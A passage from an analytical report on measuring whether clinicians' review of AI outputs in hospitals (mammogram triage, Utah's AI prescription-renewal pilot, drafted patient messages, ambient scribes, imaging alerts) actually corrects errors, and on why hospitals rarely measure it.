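This paired comparison doesn't require withholding review from anyone, since the hospital already has both versions. But only one version reaches the patient, so the comparison cannot show whether a nurse would have caught the mistake later or whether the mistake would have mattered. To measure those consequences, a study has to compare separate groups of patients. With that design, detecting a fall in the error rate from 10% to 8.7% takes about 7,900 cases in each group.

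A small trial could easily mislead a hospital that wants to drop review. With 1,000 cases in each group, the margin of error around the difference would be roughly 2.5 percentage points, so a real gain of 1.3 points from review would probably not be statistically significant, and the hospital might conclude that review adds nothing. To justify dropping review, the hospital should first decide how much loss of accuracy it would accept, then run a trial large enough to rule out a larger loss.

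Trials must be far larger to detect an effect on rare harms. If review halved the rate of dangerous errors from two per 1,000 outputs to one, detecting the difference would take about 23,500 cases in each group. A trial of low-risk messages may therefore show that reviewers rarely improve the text without showing whether they prevent an occasional dangerous error.

### Mammograms that no radiologist would read

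Old records can sometimes replace a trial, if clinicians made their decisions without AI and a hospital can run the AI on the same cases afterwards. Bernstein, Chung and colleagues (2026) did this in *A novel statistical framework for quantifying risks and benefits of AI automation*, to study a proposal to let AI clear low-risk mammograms so that radiologists read only the rest. They applied an open-source model, Mirai, to 114,229 screening mammograms from one American institution. Radiologists had read all of them, and 864 of the women were diagnosed with cancer within a year.

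The researchers calculate three versions of the *false omission rate*, the share of mammograms cleared by the AI that turn out to involve a cancer. The gross rate counts all of these cancers. The net rate counts only those that radiologists had found, because they would have missed the others anyway. The adjusted net rate also gives credit for extra cancers that radiologists might find if they had fewer mammograms to read and a larger share of those showed disease.

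| | AI rules out 36% | AI rules out 75% |
|---|---|---|
| Mammograms that no radiologist reads | 41,127 | 85,220 |
| Cancers among them (gross rate) | 49 (0.12%) | 223 (0.26%) |
| Cancers that radiologists had found (net rate) | 30 (0.07%) | 141 (0.17%) |
| False recalls avoided | 2,444 | 5,803 |

The third and fourth rows show the counterfactual value of review for the mammograms the AI would clear. At the higher threshold, having radiologists read them finds 141 cancers and causes 5,803 false recalls. That is about 41 false recalls for each cancer found, and each takes about 600 readings to find. At the lower threshold, there are about 81 false recalls and 1,370 readings per cancer found. The gross rate alone would exaggerate the loss from dropping review, because it counts all 223 cancers at the higher threshold, including 82 that radiologists had also missed.

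The adjustment for better reading is much less certain. At the lower threshold, radiologists had missed 129 cancers among the mammograms they would still read. If they caught 30% of those, they would find about 39 more cancers and lose 30, so Bernstein and colleagues describe this threshold as adding no missed cancers overall. If they caught 10%, they would find only 13 more, and screening would miss 17 more cancers overall. The 30% is hypothetical, and the researchers say the true figure is unknown. They propose measuring it in a study where radiologists read the same images with and without AI triage.

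The figure could be too high or too low. The visual search experiments described earlier suggest that people miss fewer targets when targets are more common. But cancers would still be rare after the AI cleared three quarters of the mammograms, since almost 98% of the remaining ones would show no cancer within the year. Radiologists might also recall more healthy women if they knew that the AI had flagged every remaining mammogram as suspicious.

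The one-year follow-up probably favours the radiologists. If they recalled a woman with a slow-growing cancer, a biopsy could find it at once, but a cancer they missed might not appear within the year, and the study would then count the woman as cancer-free. The radiologists also had three-dimensional images for some women, while the AI had only the standard ones. Bernstein and colleagues do not recommend either threshold. They argue that rule-out tools need prospective testing, and regulations need to change, before radiologists stop reading the images.

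### Withdrawing review in stages

Utah has started to withdraw review in practice. In January 2026, the state began a pilot in which an AI system made by Doctronic handles prescription renewal requests for about 190 drugs. The system can renew a prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days but cannot start a new drug or prescribe controlled substances. Physicians check its decisions at first, and the programme then reduces those checks in three phases.

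Published accounts differ on how many cases physicians check. *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), a commentary in *JAMA Health Forum*, puts the threshold at the first 250 patients. Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* puts it at the first 250 prescriptions in each class of medication, which could mean many times more checks. In the second phase, according to Healthesystems, physicians review every decision for the next 1,000 patients after the renewals have gone out, but Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* describes a 10% sample.

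The difference matters because 250 patients are too few to reveal rare harms. If physicians checked 250 patients and found no serious errors, the true rate could still be as high as 1.2%. If they then checked another 1,000 and again found none, the upper limit would fall to about 0.24%.

Before the launch, Doctronic compared its AI with clinicians in 500 urgent-care visits. The AI and the clinicians agreed on the treatment plan in 99.2% of cases and on the leading diagnosis in 81%, according to the company's proposal, which is attached to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026). Neither figure covers prescription renewals, where the main task is to recognise when a patient should stop or change a drug. The agreement requires monthly reports of how often physicians agree with the AI's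 approvals and refusals.

Fierce Healthcare reports the results of the first five months. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations. When the first physician asked for more information instead, a second physician reviewed the case. In 97% of cases, at least one of the two considered the renewal appropriate. The AI passed the other 28% of requests to physicians, who judged 31% of those escalations too cautious.

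For every 1,000 requests, the AI therefore recommended about 720 renewals, and the first physician questioned about 65 of them. The review could have corrected the AI in those 65 cases, but most may have been unnecessary delays, since the second physician usually sided with the AI. The second check could only raise the agreement rate, because nobody rechecked the approximately 655 renewals that the first physician had approved. Any mistakes the AI and that physician shared would have gone unnoticed.

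These figures measure agreement between the AI and physicians who worked for Doctronic and knew what the AI had recommended. Without a reference standard, the figures do not give the correction rate or the harmful-change rate. According to a State of Utah presentation, physicians agreed with the AI about as often as with each other. This suggests that the AI behaves like a typical reviewer, but it does not show whether the AI or the physicians are right. The state has since started an independent evaluation.

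About three months into the pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported no serious safety incidents. The office also relayed Doctronic's own analyses, which rated the disagreements between its AI and the physicians as carrying at most minor-to-moderate risk. But physicians were still authorising every renewal, so the absence of incidents is weak evidence of how safe the AI would be alone. The office had no robust evidence of benefits either, because it had scheduled most outcome measures for later phases. As a result, there is no good baseline from the fully reviewed period to compare with later results. Fierce Healthcare reported that the pilot was still in its first phase after seven months.

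Checking every renewal after it has gone out, as Healthesystems describes, would be more informative than the first phase. The AI's decision would take effect, and the physician's later verdict would show which renewals review would have stopped. Researchers could follow those patients to see whether the renewals harmed them. They would not see the full effect of uncorrected errors, because a physician who found a dangerous renewal would have to call the patient. Physicians may also check less carefully once the prescription has gone to the pharmacy. Checking a 10% sample would provide the same kind of evidence from far fewer cases.

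Utah announced three more pilots in October 2026, all with phased review. One, run by Nolla Health, lets an AI write first prescriptions for acne, with three stages of physician review (Bruce, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, 2026). In another, prescribers check refills before they reach patients, then in later phases check them afterwards (Holland & Knight, *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots*, 2026). In the third, physical therapists initially review AI-written exercise plans for pelvic floor problems. The state has also recruited outside evaluators (Stevens, *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators*, 2026). The evaluators could learn much more if each pilot moved a random half of its patients to the next phase first, because the other half would provide a comparison.

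### Is it ethical to withhold review?

Utah's Medical Licensing Board called for the Doctronic pilot to be suspended immediately in April 2026, saying it had learned of the programme only after it went live. In its *Medical Board Doctronic Response* (2026), the Utah Department of Commerce described agreements like the one behind the pilot as controlled tests and pointed out that a physician was still reviewing every refill. That defence applies only to the first phase, and it does not address whether patients should ever take part in a study that removes the physician.

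Critics of removing clinician review argue that a renewal gives a clinician a chance to notice something new. Daniel Aaron, a physician and legal scholar at the University of Utah, told Straight Arrow News for *Paging Dr. Algorithm* that a patient may mention a headache or a rash, and the clinician has to work out whether the drug is causing it. This is the kind of private information that ExpertTest is meant to detect. But according to Doctronic's proposal, clinicians often renew prescriptions without any contact with the patient. If so, a physician who signs off on the AI's summary would learn about the rash only if the AI had asked. Aaron's objection is therefore stronger against replacing an appointment than against removing a physician's sign-off.

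Withholding review can be justified partly because review takes physicians' time and can delay treatment. According to the proposal, all but five of Utah's counties have too few primary care physicians in at least some areas, and patients who wait for a renewal may run out of medicine. A reviewer who spoils more decisions than they correct would also leave patients worse off than having no reviewer. When informed people disagree about whether review helps, researchers can randomise patients without knowingly giving either group worse care. This justification is weaker if studies using planted errors or paired scoring have already shown that reviewers catch dangerous mistakes, so a hospital should do those studies first.

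Patients also have to know what they are agreeing to. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's agreement requires Doctronic to tell users that they are dealing with generative AI and how to complain. Its list of required disclosures does not include whether a physician will check the renewal. The state also agrees not to discipline a clinician merely for being the named prescriber on a renewal that relied on the AI. A patient could therefore see a physician's name on a prescription that no physician had read, and wrongly assume that someone had checked it. Patients can still sue the company under the agreement, but that does not correct the false impression.

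A randomised trial exposes only half of new patients to unreviewed AI decisions, and an independent committee can stop it early. Withdrawing review in stages can look more cautious, but it eventually exposes every new patient and provides no comparison group that might reveal harm. The most efficient trial would have a clinician review every case and randomise only those where they disagreed with the AI, since review changes few results when they agree. That design would be much harder to defend, because researchers would have to ignore the clinician's objection about a particular patient in half of those cases.

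Restricting a trial to low-risk cases protects patients but limits what the trial can show. A hospital that found no benefit from reviewing appointment messages would have learned very little about reviewing chemotherapy doses. For high-risk decisions such as dosing, it would have to use planted errors and paired scoring, and keep the review in place while it collected evidence.

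## What have hospitals measured, and what have they left out?

Most of the evidence so far comes from research projects rather than from hospitals' own checks on the tools they use every day. The American Hospital Association, a trade body, asks about those checks in its annual national survey on information technology. It sends the survey to hospitals' chief executives, and whoever knows most about the hospital's systems, usually the chief information officer, fills it in.

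### What the national survey asks

Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues (2025), in *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024*, analysed two years of answers for the US health department. In 2024, 71% of hospitals used predictive AI built into their electronic records, up from 66% in 2023. Hospitals that used predictive AI reported these checks on their own patients' data:

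| Check | At least a few models | All or most models | Don't know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 82% | 71% | 15% |
| Bias | 74% | 57% | 21% |
| Evaluation or monitoring after launch | 79% | 58% | 18% |

The share of hospitals that said they had checked all or most of their models rose in a year from 63% to 71% for accuracy and from 44% to 57% for bias. Only about 3% to 5% said they had checked none, and most of the others that didn't report any checks didn't know whether they had. Hospitals reported these figures themselves, and about half did not respond.

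*A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration in hospitals* cites 58.1% as the share of US hospitals that monitored AI after launch in 2024, far below the 79% in the table. The lower figure probably covers only hospitals that monitored all or most of their models, so it is less alarming than it looks.

None of the questions is about how well clinicians review AI outputs. The questionnaire gives sensitivity and specificity as examples of accuracy, and unequal false alarms across racial groups as an example of bias. A hospital could truthfully report that it had checked every model for accuracy and bias, before and after launch, without knowing how often its physicians dismiss correct sepsis alerts. When asked who is accountable for evaluation, 66% of hospitals named a dedicated AI committee, but that question too was only about evaluating models.

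The newer questionnaires have the same gap. The American Hospital Association's *2025 AHA Annual Survey Information Technology Supplement* (2025) also covers the evaluation of generative AI, with "usefulness of generated text" as its example of accuracy. The closest it comes to asking about the reviewer is a question about the share of tools whose users can see information on how the tool was developed and tested. The 2026 version (American Hospital Association, 2026) drops that question and adds others about AI agents and about particular tools in routine use, such as sepsis alerts and software that flags bleeding in the brain.

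Both versions cover monitoring of "accuracy, bias or impact" after launch. A hospital could report that it monitors impact whether it had measured how often its clinicians correct wrong outputs or had only counted the minutes saved. A separate question about corrections would distinguish the two.

Hospitals also differ in how much they check. Chang and colleagues report that 41% of independent hospitals evaluated accuracy, compared with 76% of hospitals in larger systems, apparently counting those that checked all or most of their models. *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals* (Everson, Nong and Richwine, 2025) uses the same 2024 survey and a slightly broader group of hospitals. About a third of them did not check most of their predictive models for accuracy or bias, or monitor most of them after launch. Even so, 28% of that third already used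 generative AI.

Since then, the amount of AI output to review has grown quickly. *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026) reports that 77% of hospitals used generative AI in 2025, up from 32% in 2024. Part of the increase comes from counting tools outside the electronic record, but use within the record also roughly doubled, to 61%. Seventy-three percent of hospitals used ambient AI scribes, and 42% used AI to draft messages to patients. The paper does not report how many hospitals evaluated these tools.

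### Other countries

Comparable national figures are harder to find in Europe. In March 2026, a member of the House of Lords asked the UK government how well it supported clinicians in monitoring new AI tools after launch. Merron replied for the health department that such monitoring was essential to patient safety, but that the government had not made a single, centralised assessment (*NHS: Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

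NHS England has funded 66 hospital trusts to adopt AI for chest imaging through a programme that began in 2023. *Procurement and early deployment of artificial intelligence tools for chest diagnostics* evaluated the programme's progress using 51 interviews, 57 observations and 166 documents. The study examined how trusts bought and introduced the software, a process that took longer than expected, but did not test whether radiologists improved on the software's output.

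*Requirements and key factors for the successful implementation of AI in clinical practice* reports that only a small proportion of hospitals in the European Union routinely use clinical AI, and that few independent studies have tested the tools' accuracy. The paper includes appropriate human oversight in a tool's effectiveness, along with patient safety and usability. On that view, a hospital evaluating a tool should also evaluate how people oversee it.

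### Drafted messages

Stanford Health Care ran an early test of AI-drafted replies over five weeks in the summer of 2023. Epic's software used GPT-4 to draft the replies, and clinicians could start from the draft or from a blank page. The pilot had no control group. Researchers compared the work of 162 clinicians in primary care and gastroenterology with the same clinicians' work in an earlier five-week period.

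The average clinician used 20% of the drafts available. Clinicians as a group used only about 14% (an average of 8.6 out of 59.4 each), apparently because those with more messages used a smaller share. Replies took no less time. Average reading time rose by about seven seconds and writing time by five, but neither change was statistically significant.

Clinicians' average score for the mental load of the work nevertheless fell from 61 to 47 out of 100, and their exhaustion score fell from 1.95 to 1.62 out of 4. Only 73 of the 162 completed both surveys, and those who liked the tool may have been more willing to respond. The lower mental load is also ambiguous evidence about review. Good drafts may have saved clinicians some thinking, or clinicians may have checked the drafts less carefully than they would have checked their own writing.

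Uptake was even lower in a longer rollout. *Poetic or Prosaic?* covers 30 primary care physicians from September 2023 to August 2024. They saw 21,073 drafts and used 2,264, or 11%. Use fell over time, although the physicians reported that the drafts saved time and reduced mental effort.

Rejecting a draft is also a form of review. Without the physicians, all 21,073 drafts might have gone to patients, so the value of review includes whatever patients gained because physicians ignored 18,809 of them. An uptake rate does not measure that gain, because the physicians may have rejected drafts that were dangerous or merely wordy. It also does not measure how many of the 2,264 drafts they used had errors. In the Mass General Brigham experiment, 7.1% of GPT-4's drafts could have put a patient at risk. At that rate, about 160 of the used drafts would have been risky before editing, though physicians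 may have discarded the worst ones.

*Poetic or Prosaic?* also had physicians rate messages for effectiveness, possible misunderstanding and harm, without knowing how each had been written. The ratings correlated strongly with BERTScore, an automated measure of how similar two texts are in meaning. The paper suggests that hospitals could combine such scores with physicians' feedback to evaluate drafts on a large scale. But a high similarity between the draft and the final message means that the physician changed little, so a dangerous draft sent unedited would get a perfect score.

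Ohio State University's medical centre examined the drafts more closely. *Use of a Medical Communication Framework* (Lee, 2025) describes its pilot, which ran from September 2023 to April 2024 with six primary care clinicians and a version of Epic's tool based on the older GPT-3.5. Analysts rewrote the model's instructions several times. Two clinicians left early, and the other four all voted against adopting the tool. They said that reviewing and editing the drafts increased their mental burden and that existing software could do much the same job.

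Two physicians then assessed 201 drafts from the final rounds. They found shortcomings in the information in 89 drafts (44%), most often because the draft did not address what the patient wanted to know. At least one of them judged 11 of the 139 drafts answering general messages "simply wrong". The assessment could have missed serious errors, because the physicians saw only the patient's message and the draft. Without the chart, they could not have noticed if a draft gave the wrong dose of a patient's medicine. They also assessed unedited drafts, so the study does not show what clinicians would have corrected.

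*Beyond accuracy and time saved* (Wang and Wang, 2026) reviewed 17 studies of generative AI in hospital paperwork and messaging. Perceived workload, logged time, adoption and safety did not consistently improve together, so hospitals can't measure one and assume the others followed. Drafts could be good on average and still contain consequential errors or take substantial work to verify. A hospital that measures only satisfaction could therefore expand a tool whose errors its clinicians often miss.

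### Ambient scribes

Scribe evaluations have often focused on clinicians' working lives. Of the studies that Richwine and colleagues cite, one examined documentation burden and burnout, and another examined clinicians' time and the number of visits. These outcomes matter to a hospital deciding whether to pay for a scribe, but they can't show whether the signed notes are more accurate than the drafts.

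The pilot at the University of California, Davis, did measure accuracy. According to *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, physicians found omissions in 18% of 356 drafts, invented statements in 11.5%, and real information that the AI had wrongly included or attributed in 9.3%. One draft included an instruction for the patient to start aspirin for ankle pain, which was not the plan. Another wrongly listed the patient as having diabetes.

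The physicians who assessed the drafts had seen the patients and would sign the notes. They usually assessed the drafts within hours, which helped because they still remembered the visit. But if a physician overlooked an error, the study didn't record it. The 5.3% of drafts with a potentially serious mistake therefore includes only those in which the physician noticed one, and the errors physicians miss matter most for judging sign-off.

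The researchers also combined the ratings into a quality score that could hide dangerous errors. Each draft started with one point for each of four types of problem and lost 0.2 points for each step of severity on the five-point scale. A draft with one error of the highest severity and no other faults would still score 3 out of 4. The median score was 4.

The hospital could have made a first estimate of the correction rate by having someone other than the signing physician score the signed versions of the same notes. The estimate would have been rough, because only 19 drafts had a serious error. If the physicians had corrected 15 of those (79%), the true rate could plausibly lie anywhere between 57% and 91%. Even so, the hospital would have learned more about its reviewers from this estimate than from the share of words they changed.

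### Alerts and image readings

Hospitals can compare an AI's alerts and image readings with what later turned out to be true. *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration in hospitals* describes a tool for diagnosing COVID-19 that researchers followed for 19 weeks after launch. Its area under the curve, the chance that it ranks a random patient with the disease above one without it, was about 0.70, ranging from 0.66 to 0.74. Such tracking can reveal that a model is getting worse. The hospital would also need data on clinicians' decisions to find out whether they compensate for a weak model.

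*Facilitators and Barriers to Implementing AI in Routine Medical Imaging* reviewed 38 studies of imaging AI in or near clinical use. Of these, 21 analysed performance metrics, 10 analysed time stamps, and 11 surveyed clinicians. The surveys most often asked clinicians how they thought the AI had affected their diagnoses and efficiency. Such judgments can be misleading. In the planted-error simulation with drafted messages, most participants trusted drafts whose errors they had missed.

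Some radiology departments do not yet monitor their AI in routine use. In interviews with radiologists for *How Do Radiologists Currently Monitor AI in Radiology and What Challenges Do They Face?*, ten participants were not monitoring AI, largely because their projects were still at an early stage. People who had evaluated a tool often went back and compared its results with the radiologists' reports, which is relatively simple to do.

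That comparison uses the reviewer's judgment as the reference standard. Suppose an AI flags findings on 60 of 1,000 scans, and the radiologists' signed reports confirm 45 of them, reject 15 and add ten that the AI missed. The audit will count 25 AI errors and no radiologist errors. If later scans show that three of the 15 rejected findings were real, the radiologists wrongly rejected three correct outputs, but the audit has counted those as AI false alarms. The audit will also omit any finding that both the AI and the radiologists missed.

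The same audit could be extended to test whether the radiologists' departures from the AI made the readings more accurate overall. The hospital would have to follow up only the 25 disagreements, using biopsies, later scans or an independent panel, because review changed nothing in the other 975 cases. To estimate the full correction rate, it would also have to check a sample of the cases where the radiologists and the AI agreed, since those may include errors that both missed.

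Response rates alone are even less informative. Physicians did not answer most of the emails about cancer progression, but that does not show whether the predictions were wrong.

### What each evaluation reported

The table compares four evaluations of tools in use or on trial in clinical care with two older or retrospective studies that measured more. "Not reported" means the evaluation did not include that result.

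| Evaluation | AI error rate before review | Error rate after review | Harmful changes | Override outcomes | AI-alone comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Message drafts, Stanford, 2023 | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported |
| Message drafts, Ohio State, 2023–24 | 44% of drafts had shortcomings in information | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported |
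| Scribe notes, Davis, 2024 | 5.3% had a potentially serious error | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported |
| Prescription renewals, Utah, 2026 | First physician questioned 9% of recommended renewals; no reference standard | No reference standard | No reference standard | A second physician's opinion only | Not yet; physicians still approved every renewal |
| Dictated notes, two US health systems, 2016 | 63.6% had a significant error; 14.7% after a transcriptionist | 7.8% | Only the net change | Not reported | Unedited draft scored for errors |
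| Past mammograms, NHS, 2026 | About 7.5% wrong | About 4% wrong | Under 2% of correct outputs | About 76% of overrides right | Can be estimated from the results |

The dictation and mammogram studies could fill in more of the table without a new statistical method because they had the original output and a reference standard independent of the reviewer's opinion.

The hospitals with empty cells may have taken these measurements without publishing them, since hospitals often keep quality reviews internal. A department may, for example, know its physicians' error rates. But other hospitals cannot learn from unpublished reviews, and patients and regulators cannot check them.

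### A duty to review and a duty to show that review works

A clinician can follow the recommendations of the US Food and Drug Administration, the European Union and the World Health Organization, as Toro-Tobon describes them, by checking the output and signing it. A duty to show that review works would instead require the hospital to produce evidence, such as the correction rate and harmful-change rate for each tool, and to change the arrangement if the results were poor.

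The Texas law on diagnostic AI requires review, but a physician who reads every AI-generated record and misses every error has still reviewed them. Green's proposal would require agencies to publish evidence that their oversight works. Utah's agreement with Doctronic falls between the two, because the company must report how often physicians agree with its AI but not how often either is right.

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively and stay aware of their own tendency to over-rely on the output. This goes further than requiring a signature, but it only covers design, so a system can make errors easy to correct without anyone counting how many errors clinicians correct.

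The Food and Drug Administration requires evidence about the AI itself. The American Hospital Association's *AHA Response to HHS RFI on AI in Health Care* cites the agency's premarket testing of AI devices for safety and efficacy, along with federal rules or standards on privacy, cybersecurity and transparency. Premarket testing can show how well a device worked in a study, but a hospital's clinicians may have less time, different patients or less experience with the tool than the people in that study.

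Many of the tools that clinicians review never go through such testing. Toro-Tobon points out that hospitals often develop their own risk scores for emergency departments and that these are often unregulated, as is much of the general-purpose generative AI in primary care. Diagnostic AI in radiology, by contrast, counts as medical device software. The clinician's review may therefore be the main safeguard for an AI scribe or message drafter, and nobody has to show how many errors that review catches.

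### Why hospitals haven't measured it

Part of the explanation is that the evidence isn't kept, because legal advice and the Washington ruling on visit recordings give clinics little reason to save AI drafts. A clinic that deletes its drafts can still test its clinicians with planted errors, but it cannot measure how well they reviewed last year's notes.

Scoring is also time-consuming. The Davis researchers asked each physician to assess 20 drafts and sent regular reminders, but the median physician assessed 11, even though entering an assessment took a median of only 38 seconds. A proper comparison takes much longer, because an expert has to check the draft and the signed note against the recording and the chart. At ten minutes a note, checking the roughly 1,900 notes needed to find 100 with a serious error would take about 320 hours. The Davis researchers acknowledge that even their brief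 human assessments might be impractical for long-term monitoring.

Expert scorers don't always agree, and resolving their differences takes more time. The two physicians at Ohio State worked through half the drafts together to settle their definitions, then assessed the rest separately. Their agreement was still only moderate (a kappa of 0.55 for general messages and 0.59 for clerical ones), and they had to discuss every difference. The English chest-imaging programme also had trouble finding staff time, and its data were uneven across trusts.

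Vendors hold some of the data, including the editing figures that were missing for most of the Davis notes. Richwine and colleagues found that 77% of US hospitals that use AI to draft patient messages get the tool only from their electronic records vendor. That vendor decides which logs the software keeps and how easily a hospital can export them. Hospitals could require access to the original drafts and viewing times in their contracts, though a small hospital may have little bargaining power.

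Recorded misses could also create legal risk. Suppose an audit finds that a hospital's physicians catch 40% of planted errors, and a patient is later harmed by an error of the same kind. The patient's lawyer could argue that the hospital knew its review was unreliable and kept relying on it. An override log creates a similar risk for the individual clinician, as Toro-Tobon's thyroid example suggests, because it would show that the AI flagged the cancer and the physician dismissed it. A hospital that doesn't measure its review avoids creating such records, but it also can't show that the review was sound.

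Many hospital leaders also see human review as necessary regardless of its measured value. Becker's Hospital Review's *Hospitals hesitant to adopt fully autonomous AI* reports a November 2025 survey, released by the company Carta Healthcare, in which healthcare leaders considered unsupervised AI risky in high-stakes care and preferred to use AI to support clinicians. The Davis researchers similarly concluded that careful review "remains imperative", although they had measured the errors in the drafts, not how many of those errors physicians corrected.

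Even if a hospital intends to keep review whatever the results, a study of its value could change how clinicians do the work. If physicians corrected most wrong doses but few omissions, for example, the hospital could have the software list topics discussed in the visit that are missing from the draft. If physicians missed more errors at the end of a long clinic, the hospital could give them protected time to review the notes.
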